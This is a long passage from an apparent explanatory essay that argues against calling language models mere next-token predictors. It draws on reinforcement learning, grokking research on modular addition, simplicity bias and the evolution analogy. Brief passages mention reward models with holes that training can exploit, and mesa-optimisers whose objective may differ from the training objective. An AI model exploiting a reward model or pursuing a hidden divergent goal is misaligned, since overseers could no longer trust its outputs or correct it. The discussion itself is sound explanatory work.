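The general proof works the same way. One can rewrite any efficient computer program as a circuit of units that each add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. The predictor writes each unit's result as a new token, which later units can use as input. Training text that contains every intermediate result also makes learning feasible, because each step becomes a separate linear problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently. So a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, given the right training texts.

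Malach also trained a fairly simple four-layer network on four-digit multiplication problems with every step written out. It got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 percent for GPT-4.

The theorem applies only when the training text spells out the steps, and human authors usually leave out most of theirs. It therefore doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text produces such a predictor. It does show that a very simple operation, repeated with its own results as input, can produce a deep computation.

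### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of good example answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), developers used only this objective before reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce output that scores well.

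When the scores come from human preferences, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. They train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people picked score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that people prefer A.
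3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

In the last step there is no "actual next token" to compare with. The score belongs to the whole answer, which nobody had written before. A perfect predictor of human text would repeat common mistakes as often as people make them, but here a mistake costs reward if the reward model detects it. (It may not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a learned reward model is only an approximation, with holes that training can exploit.)

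### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

For some tasks a program can do the scoring. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that these scores are reliable, unlike noisy human preferences, but that the model may rarely succeed.

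A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failures, in proportion to these advantages. Because the attempts usually include long stretches of working that the model wrote itself, training can reinforce useful intermediate steps that no human wrote down.

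If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems where a model most needs to learn something new.

All this still works by adjusting the probabilities of tokens, so a sceptic could fairly describe the arithmetic as weighted next-token prediction. In a variant called rejection fine-tuning, developers keep the model's successful attempts and train it to predict them. But because the model generates the text and the selection depends on results, the probability of a token no longer estimates how a person would have continued.

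### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning on checked answers greatly raises test scores. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the maths benchmarks when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

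A model given many attempts also has more chances to guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

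Some later results fit this picture. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A base model got 10 percent of its attempts right, and the version trained with reinforcement learning got 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent of the improvement.

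Only four percent of the tokens were borrowed, but each one changes everything that the base model writes afterwards, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. The right tokens also weren't easy to find without the trained model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) had reported that a base model can match reinforcement learning with no further training if sampling favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that this helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

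Other researchers have built tasks that the base model fails even after many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the pretraining text could not have contained solutions. Their starting model solved no puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and returned to the pass-or-fail reward once the model had begun to improve. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family.

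In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network on rules for replacing strings of symbols, one step at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol within a length limit that was too short for solving harder problems step by step. At the two hardest levels, the model before this reward training solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the rewarded model solved some problems within 16. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check how it did so, and they found that it had merged several steps into valid shortcuts that never appeared in the pretraining text. They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. In seven of nine circuits, that model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

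Combining skills is a harder case to judge. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to apply functions to strings of letters, one function at a time. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to apply combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions, while next-token training on the same data did not. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on chains of three to five sub-problems only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

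These results conflict less than they seem to. In an online summary of their work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the findings of Yue and colleagues hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well given many attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea on small models by controlling all the training data. They pretrained the models on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved only the reliability of single attempts. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, the models also learned to solve problems that the base model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) likewise argues that what reinforcement learning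 adds depends on whether the base model can already produce complete solutions, has only the separate skills, or lacks some of those too.

Two attempts to overcome the limit that Yue and colleagues found are less conclusive. Cai and colleagues raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5, but their method includes some solutions written by a teacher model, which may account for part of the gain. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve only when it followed supervised fine-tuning, and widened that range when applied directly to a base model. Supervised fine-tuning can't fully explain the limit, though, because the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

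Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the view that the objective makes language models shallow. If reinforcement learning creates abilities, then next-token prediction doesn't account for everything current models can do. If it only makes existing abilities reliable, then next-token prediction alone had already produced a model that could, at least occasionally, solve competition problems with sound reasoning.

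### Play-Doh, WD-40 and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues use post-training to argue that language models have acquired a new function. On an influential view, a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and this can change. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy, which gave it a new function. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so its function is still just to displace water. Developers have reworked language models to answer questions and give advice, as Play-Doh's manufacturer reworked the cleaner, so on this view the models have become more than next-token predictors.

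This is a good reply to someone who says that a chatbot is only for predicting text. But it reveals little about the mechanism, since the original putty could clean a wall or amuse a child with the same chemistry. It also doesn't apply to base models, which developers have trained only to predict text.

A second argument from Grzankowski and colleagues does cover base models. They compare the "just next-token prediction" view with the gene's-eye view in biology, popularised by Richard Dawkins, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. They think the gene's-eye view leaves too much out. For example, some "selfish" genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand them, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. The philosopher David Hull accordingly distinguished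 replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success in the world determines which replicators get copied.

In the comparison, tokens are the replicators, and sentences and paragraphs are the interactors. Predicting tokens one by one explains how a paragraph is assembled, but not how it is organised into a sensible answer. Grzankowski and colleagues say the model must also have learned a network of relations among tokens, and that calling it "just" a next-token predictor hides this.

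The analogy is imperfect because natural selection acts on whole organisms, whereas pretraining scores each token separately, and no part of the loss measures whether a paragraph works as a whole. Reinforcement learning, which scores complete answers, fits the comparison much better. A sceptic can also accept that there is a network of relations among tokens and say that this is what "shallow statistics" means. The argument shows that we need a description of what the model has learned, but not whether that description will be shallow.

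### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI models solved a number of open problems in mathematics. A model can't look up a proof that nobody has written, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve stored text. They are much weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because the models were not trained on prediction alone, and we can't tell from the results how much pretraining contributed and how much later training did.

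### Why base models still matter

A sceptic can give up step 1 for chatbots and restate the argument for base models, where the step is true. The restated argument matters for chatbots too, because reinforcement learning starts from what pretraining produced. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining text contained several simplifying steps in a row. When such sequences were rare, reinforcement learning never reliably found the shortcuts, even if the text contained as many simplifying steps overall. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found something similar when they moved familiar arithmetic into a new kind of story. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to the new setting, even for the longest problems, when that setting made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent or less.

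Some habits that models acquire from predicting text also survive post-training. If pretraining could produce only shallow statistics, reinforcement learning would have to build everything else from attempts that almost always failed and so rarely earned a reward to learn from.

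## Simple objectives and the complex solutions they select

The argument's third step is that a system trained on a simple objective learns a simple mechanism. This holds for a bigram table, which only looks up a row. But developers train large language models with hundreds of billions of parameters on the same loss. Since the table and these models share an objective, the objective can't explain how they differ.

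### What the short description leaves out

Part of the difference comes from which mechanisms each model can implement. A bigram table is a fixed grid of numbers, so fitting it produces a table whatever the objective. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A transformer's parameters can be set so that it counts word pairs, but also so that it does things no table of practical size could do. Training also needs enough computation to find settings that go beyond counting, and a run that stops early may end up with little more than counts.

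The training text matters just as much. If it is the letter *a* repeated a billion times, the best possible mechanism outputs *a* every time. If it is a list of multiplications such as "731 × 248 = 181288", the best mechanism has to get the products right, either by multiplying or by storing an enormous number of answers. The formula for the loss is the same in both cases. "Predict the next token" is a short description only because it leaves out the text, and the loss depends on every token of that text.

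A mechanism can be complex even if its origin is simple to explain. "A river wore away the rock" is a short and roughly true account of how the Grand Canyon formed, but an accurate map of the canyon has to be detailed. "Gradient descent lowered the prediction loss" is a similar account of how a base model got its parameters. It is short because it describes one rule applied repeatedly, but applying a rule for long enough to varied material can produce something intricate. The error in step 3 is to infer that the mechanism is simple because the account of its origin is simple.

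### How a small network learned to add

Large language models are hard to analyze, so some of the clearest evidence about step 3 comes from much smaller networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small artificial datasets and found that accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted all their training examples. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

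In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a single-layer transformer does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Their clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict their sum as the next token. This is next-token prediction on a tiny language, with the loss computed only on the answer.

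There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right and still failed on the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. By then, according to Nanda and colleagues, it was adding like this:

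1. It places each number on a circle, by representing it as the cosine and sine of an angle. For numbers a and b, the angles are wa and wb, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers.
2. It combines the two positions using identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

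On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identities then give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1. In the last step, 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

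With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles. Adding one to a number moves it 14 places around one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. If we add the five scores with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. When they removed any one of the five circles' contributions from the output scores, the loss rose sharply. When they removed almost everything except these five contributions, the loss fell by 70 percent. So the network was using the circles, and its remaining activity slightly hurt its performance.

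They also tracked the change during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually came to use the circles to answer the training pairs, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. It then lost the memorised answers, and only then did it suddenly start getting new pairs right.

The main cause of the switch was weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Parameters stay large only if the prediction loss keeps pushing them back up. The circles solve the task with smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so once the networks had learned the circles, weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched. With enough training pairs there was no delay, and performance on training pairs and new pairs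 improved together.

So one training run, with the same objective throughout, produced a lookup table and then a calculation. A sceptic who called the network's mechanism shallow would have been correct after 1,000 passes but wrong after 15,000.

The prediction loss didn't select the calculation by itself. It needed help from weight decay, which is another reason not to infer the mechanism from the objective. Developers commonly use weight decay on language models too. Memorising also helps less when a model sees most of its training text only once, because remembering one document word for word doesn't directly help it predict the next document.

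An algorithm similar to the one-layer addition network's also appears in models trained on ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an openly available model, represents numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and adds them with a version of that algorithm. When the researchers replaced the activity of 20 of its 448 attention heads with activity from a different sum, they got more than 80 percent of the effect of replacing all 448. They conjecture that circles help because a model that placed numbers along a straight line would have to read positions off it extremely precisely.

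*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reuses one compact set of components for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers had expected it to use its separate representations of months and weekdays for the calendar questions. These results show that pretraining on text can produce a general procedure, although language models also do plenty of arithmetic with narrow rules of thumb.

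### Different algorithms for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, concluded that networks trained on the same objective and the same data can learn different algorithms, which would mean that the objective does not fix the mechanism. They trained many small transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used one they call the Pizza.

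The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing numbers on a circle, but instead of adding angles it finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, half past six. Both pairs add up to 1, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line through those two directions. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza the midpoint falls in.

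This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three.

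According to Zhong and colleagues, the choice of algorithm depends on how the network is built. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which suit the network's other layers. To test this, they weakened attention by blending what the heads had learned with a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike:

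attention used = α × learned pattern + (1 − α) × fixed pattern

Most networks used the Clock when α was near 1 and the Pizza when it was near 0. Wider networks, which have more powerful ordinary layers, needed a higher α before they switched to the Clock. All of these networks added perfectly, but so did many others that didn't arrange their numbers in circles. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks and 6 percent of the successful four-layer ones had circles.

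Other researchers think that Zhong and colleagues exaggerate the differences. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each circle narrows down the answer, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify a number below 15. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that its neurons, taken together, formed the same disc of midpoints as a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues also needs correcting at the second step, where the network combines its two numbers, but not in its description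 of the circles or the final scoring.

The dispute has limited bearing on step 3. If Zhong and colleagues are right, even the objective and the data together do not determine the algorithm. If their critics are right, these networks are much more alike, but researchers could discover this only by looking inside them, and the algorithm the networks share is still a way of computing sums.

How complicated a mechanism looks can also depend on the tools researchers use to examine it. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier algorithm than networks that learn addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they seemed messier because they had been analysed with mathematics suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven numbers, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6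 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network's circles reappear when the numbers are expressed as these powers.

### The comparison with evolution

Many critics of the argument from the objective compare training with evolution. The philosopher Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, distinguishes how a model is trained from what it does once trained. Training minimises errors in matching strings of text, but it doesn't follow that the trained model only matches strings. Natural selection maximises fitness, yet the best ways of maximising it turned out to include seeing, flying and having a model of the world. Chalmers thinks that minimising prediction error might similarly require new processes. For example, a good model of the New York subway would greatly help to predict what people write about it.

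Chalmers leaves it to experiments to determine whether current language models have such processes, and he put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent. One can therefore reject the argument from the objective without believing that the models have these processes or are likely to be conscious.

The blogger Scott Alexander develops the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, or even about how a good grade might eventually lead to children. They are just doing maths. A monk can use a brain that evolved to promote reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander thinks that "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does,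 and distinguishes several levels:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | The brain predicts what its senses will register next | The network predicts the next token |
| What learning produces | Ways of doing sums or anticipating a tiger | Ways of doing sums or continuing a story |
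| Low-level machinery | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity in the network |

Alexander admits that comparing evolution with next-token prediction mixes levels, since evolution is on the top row of the table and next-token prediction is on the second. Alexander keeps the comparison because it is easy to grasp.

As an example of low-level machinery, Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited width. This is a next-token task, and it requires the model to track how many characters the current line already contains. Claude represents the count as a position on a winding curve in six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare one number with another. The curve is a compromise between using a separate dimension for each possible count, which would take too many dimensions, and using a single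 straight line, which would be too imprecise. It resembles the circles in modular addition, and nothing about it is visible in the objective.

Another weakness of the comparison with evolution, besides the mixed levels, is that evolution shapes a brain very indirectly. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection, and much depends on growth and learning. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network itself. This leaves less room for the trained model to drift away from prediction, and a base model working on ordinary text does nothing that obviously departs from prediction the way a monk's celibacy departs from reproduction.

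This difference is relevant to how closely a model's mechanism serves prediction, but a mechanism can serve prediction closely and still be complex. Gradient descent acted directly on the modular addition network's parameters, with no genome or development in between, and the network still learned to use trigonometry to add.

I think a more serious weakness is that evolution often produces simple things.

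Selecting for fitness produces complex results only where complexity improves fitness. Most living things are single cells, and fish that move into dark caves tend to lose their eyes over the generations. Evolution therefore shows that a simple criterion can produce an elaborate mechanism, but not that next-token prediction has produced one. Whether it has depends on what helps in predicting text.

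*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes optimisers from the systems they produce. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well on an objective. The network it produces need not be an optimiser, even if it scores very well. For example, a bigram table has the lowest loss of any predictor that uses only the previous word, but it doesn't search for anything. A trained network could also run its own search, for instance through possible plans. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective might differ from the one used in training. So "the model is only trying to predict the next word" is a claim about the mechanism, and it needs evidence about how the model works internally.

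### Brains as predictors

On the second row of the table, Alexander makes a bolder claim, that people are next-token predictors in the same sense as language models. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when a prediction is wrong. On this account, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". If this is right, and if people can think, then learning by prediction doesn't rule out thought.

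In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) agree that the training of AI models resembles prominent theories of the brain, but they think the differences are large. An animal can reduce its prediction errors by changing its expectations or by acting on the world, and it chooses much of its own experience by moving around and exploring. A language model starts by learning passively from data that people selected. Children also learn a good deal about objects and people before they speak, and later attach language to that knowledge. Someone who hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" therefore already knows what happens when a cup falls. Robot developers often reverse this order, starting with a language model and adding images and actions.

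Pezzulo and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that brains get their structure from prediction alone. Cells in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region help animals keep track of where they are, and some of their organised activity appears before the animal has explored anywhere. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with fewer than 400 neurons, largely produces movements from a repertoire it had from the start. If evolution supplied this structure, the abilities of brains are weaker evidence for what prediction can achieve by itself.

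These are good objections to the claim that people and language models learn in the same way, but they do little to support step 3. A model that has never handled a cup may have gaps in what it knows about cups, but those gaps don't make its mechanism simple. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves grant that, by predicting text, language models have extracted regularities about subtle aspects of physical and social reality.

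### Whether networks prefer simple functions

A sceptic can argue for step 3 without relying on the objective. If neural networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions, meaning simple overall mappings from inputs to outputs, then training should settle on the simplest function that predicts text well, and that may be shallow statistics.

There is good evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs and calculating how far a compression method could shorten the list. A function that always returns 0 compresses to almost nothing, whereas a list of coin flips hardly compresses. They then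 set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with the probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. When they weakened the bias toward simple functions, by starting training from more widely spread parameters, the networks did worse on simple functions. Both versions did badly on very complex functions.

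Another of their experiments shows why this doesn't justify step 3. They built learners that rejected every function above a chosen level of complexity. When the limit was below the target function's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit even the training examples. A preference for simplicity affects which of the functions that fit the data a network learns, but when the data come from something complex, no very simple function fits. Networks can then learn something complicated, as they did when trained on random labels, which they memorised.

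Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off with a formula. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest complete description of its training data:

total cost = bits to describe the mechanism + number of examples × extra bits per example from imperfect predictions

In an invented example, a crude shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes half a bit on every example, while a better mechanism takes 10,000 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut has the smaller total, at 1,500 bits against 10,100. After 22,500 examples, the better mechanism has the smaller total, and the gap grows with each further example.

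Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether a digit was less than or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few images and switched to shape when they had more. Across variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, where 1 would be perfect.

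We cannot assume that this trade-off carries over from small image networks to language models. If it holds even roughly, however, it favours elaborate mechanisms. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens, so an improvement of one millionth of a bit per token saves 15 million bits, enough to store nearly two million characters of plain text. A mechanism can therefore be quite complicated and still save more bits than it takes to describe.

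A complex mechanism can be shallow. In another version of the digit task, each image had a small mark at its edge, and the marks predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did. With enough images, the networks largely stopped using shape and memorised the marks, so they would make mistakes as soon as the marks changed. More data made the mechanism more complex and, for most purposes, worse. A language model could likewise have a complex mechanism that relies on an enormous number of superficial clues.

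However, a preference for simplicity can work against shallow mechanisms. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters small, as weight decay does, strongly favours functions that a short program could produce. In modular addition, weight decay removed the memorised answers and kept the trigonometric method. A program that can add any two numbers on the clock needs only a few lines, far fewer than a list of thousands of separate sums.

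It is also unclear what "simple" means here. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a description that is short in one language can be long in another. Modular multiplication looked messy until researchers described it in terms of powers. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every predictor favours simplicity in some description language. A sceptic who says that networks prefer simple functions therefore has to name a measure of simplicity and show that shallow statistics are simple by that measure and still predict text as well as large models do.

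Human text contains grammar, arithmetic, gossip, legal argument and the street plans of real cities. The simplest function that predicts all of it well may still be very complex, just as a map of London with no unnecessary lines still has to show thousands of streets. The simplicity of the objective gives no reason to believe that language models never get near that function, or that superficial patterns are enough to reach the loss they do. A sceptic could still make both claims, but they would have to be supported by evidence about text and how predictable it is.

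## What the lowest possible prediction loss requires

Some AI researchers think predicting text is so demanding that a model can do it very well only by understanding what the text is about. If they are right, shallow statistics can't reach the lowest losses, and the training objective is a reason to expect an elaborate mechanism rather than a simple one.

### Sutskever, Hinton and Gelman

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether a model that learns to predict what people write could do more than match people. Sutskever thought it could, because "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token. He agreed that this is statistics, but argued that to compress the statistics of human writing, a model has to work out what in the world produces them, including the fact that people have thoughts,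 feelings and ideas. He thought such a model could also guess what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person exists.

Sutskever gave a well-known example the same year, in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and confusing clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that predicting that name, the next token, requires understanding the whole story.

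A table of recent words would be useless here, since the words just before the culprit's name would be the same whoever did it. But a reader can guess from the conventions of detective novels as well as from the evidence. The culprit is seldom the most obvious suspect, and is usually someone the author has mentioned often enough for the reader to remember. A reader who knew only these conventions would do much better than chance. Following the case would improve the prediction further, but a good guess at the name doesn't prove that the guesser understood the case.

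Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the stronger claim that understanding is the only way to be really good at predicting the next word, so that by training a system to do this "you're actually forcing it to understand". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, objects that a lot of useful autocomplete, including his own, relies on shallow understanding. In research meetings, someone describes a problem, it reminds him of a related one, and he repeats what he has said before. These answers take him little effort and often help more than working on the problem directly, which his colleagues have usually tried already. Occasionally he gets stuck and has to reason carefully, which he finds as different from his usual style as running is from jogging. Gelman suspects that Hinton is mistaken about people, because someone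 who always thinks hard may not notice how much others get done without it.

In the comments, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter replied that a system can't give sensible answers or use pronouns unless it keeps track of who did what to whom, and that researchers tend to call whatever does this a model of the world. He also recalled the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's theory that people turn chains of reasoning they have worked through into quick associations. Gelman's effortless answers may therefore draw on years of hard thinking.

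Gelman's objection works against anyone who infers understanding from merely good answers. It is weaker against a claim about *really* good prediction, because Gelman himself describes moments when association isn't enough. A model that could only associate would predict his words badly at those moments. The force of the objection then depends on how often such moments occur in text and how much they add to the loss.

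In November 2025, Sutskever emphasised how far actual models fell short, telling Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Sutskever described a model that fixes one bug in a program by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that reinforcement learning was partly responsible, but also said it is hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, so any mistake might come from a chance gap in that data. These remarks about what the models of the day had learned don't contradict his 2023 account of what it takes to predict text "well enough".

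### The floor under the loss

How good "well enough" can be has an exact answer. Let p be the probability with which a token really follows a given text, and q the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

loss = entropy + divergence

Entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if a predictor knew all the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or divergence for short, is the extra loss from using the wrong ones. Suppose writers continue "Anna dropped the" with *glass* half the time and *ball* half the time, but a model gives *glass* a probability of 1/4 and *ball* 3/4. The model's loss is 2 bits when the word is *glass* and 0.415 bits when it is *ball*, an average of 1.21 bits. The entropy is 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.21 bits.

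Training can lower only the divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p for every possible next token. A model therefore has the lowest possible loss only if it gives the true probabilities after every text that can occur. For human writing, the "true probability" is an idealisation, since most long passages occur only once and nobody can count how often each continuation follows. Researchers therefore treat the text they have as a sample from a much larger imagined supply of the same kind.

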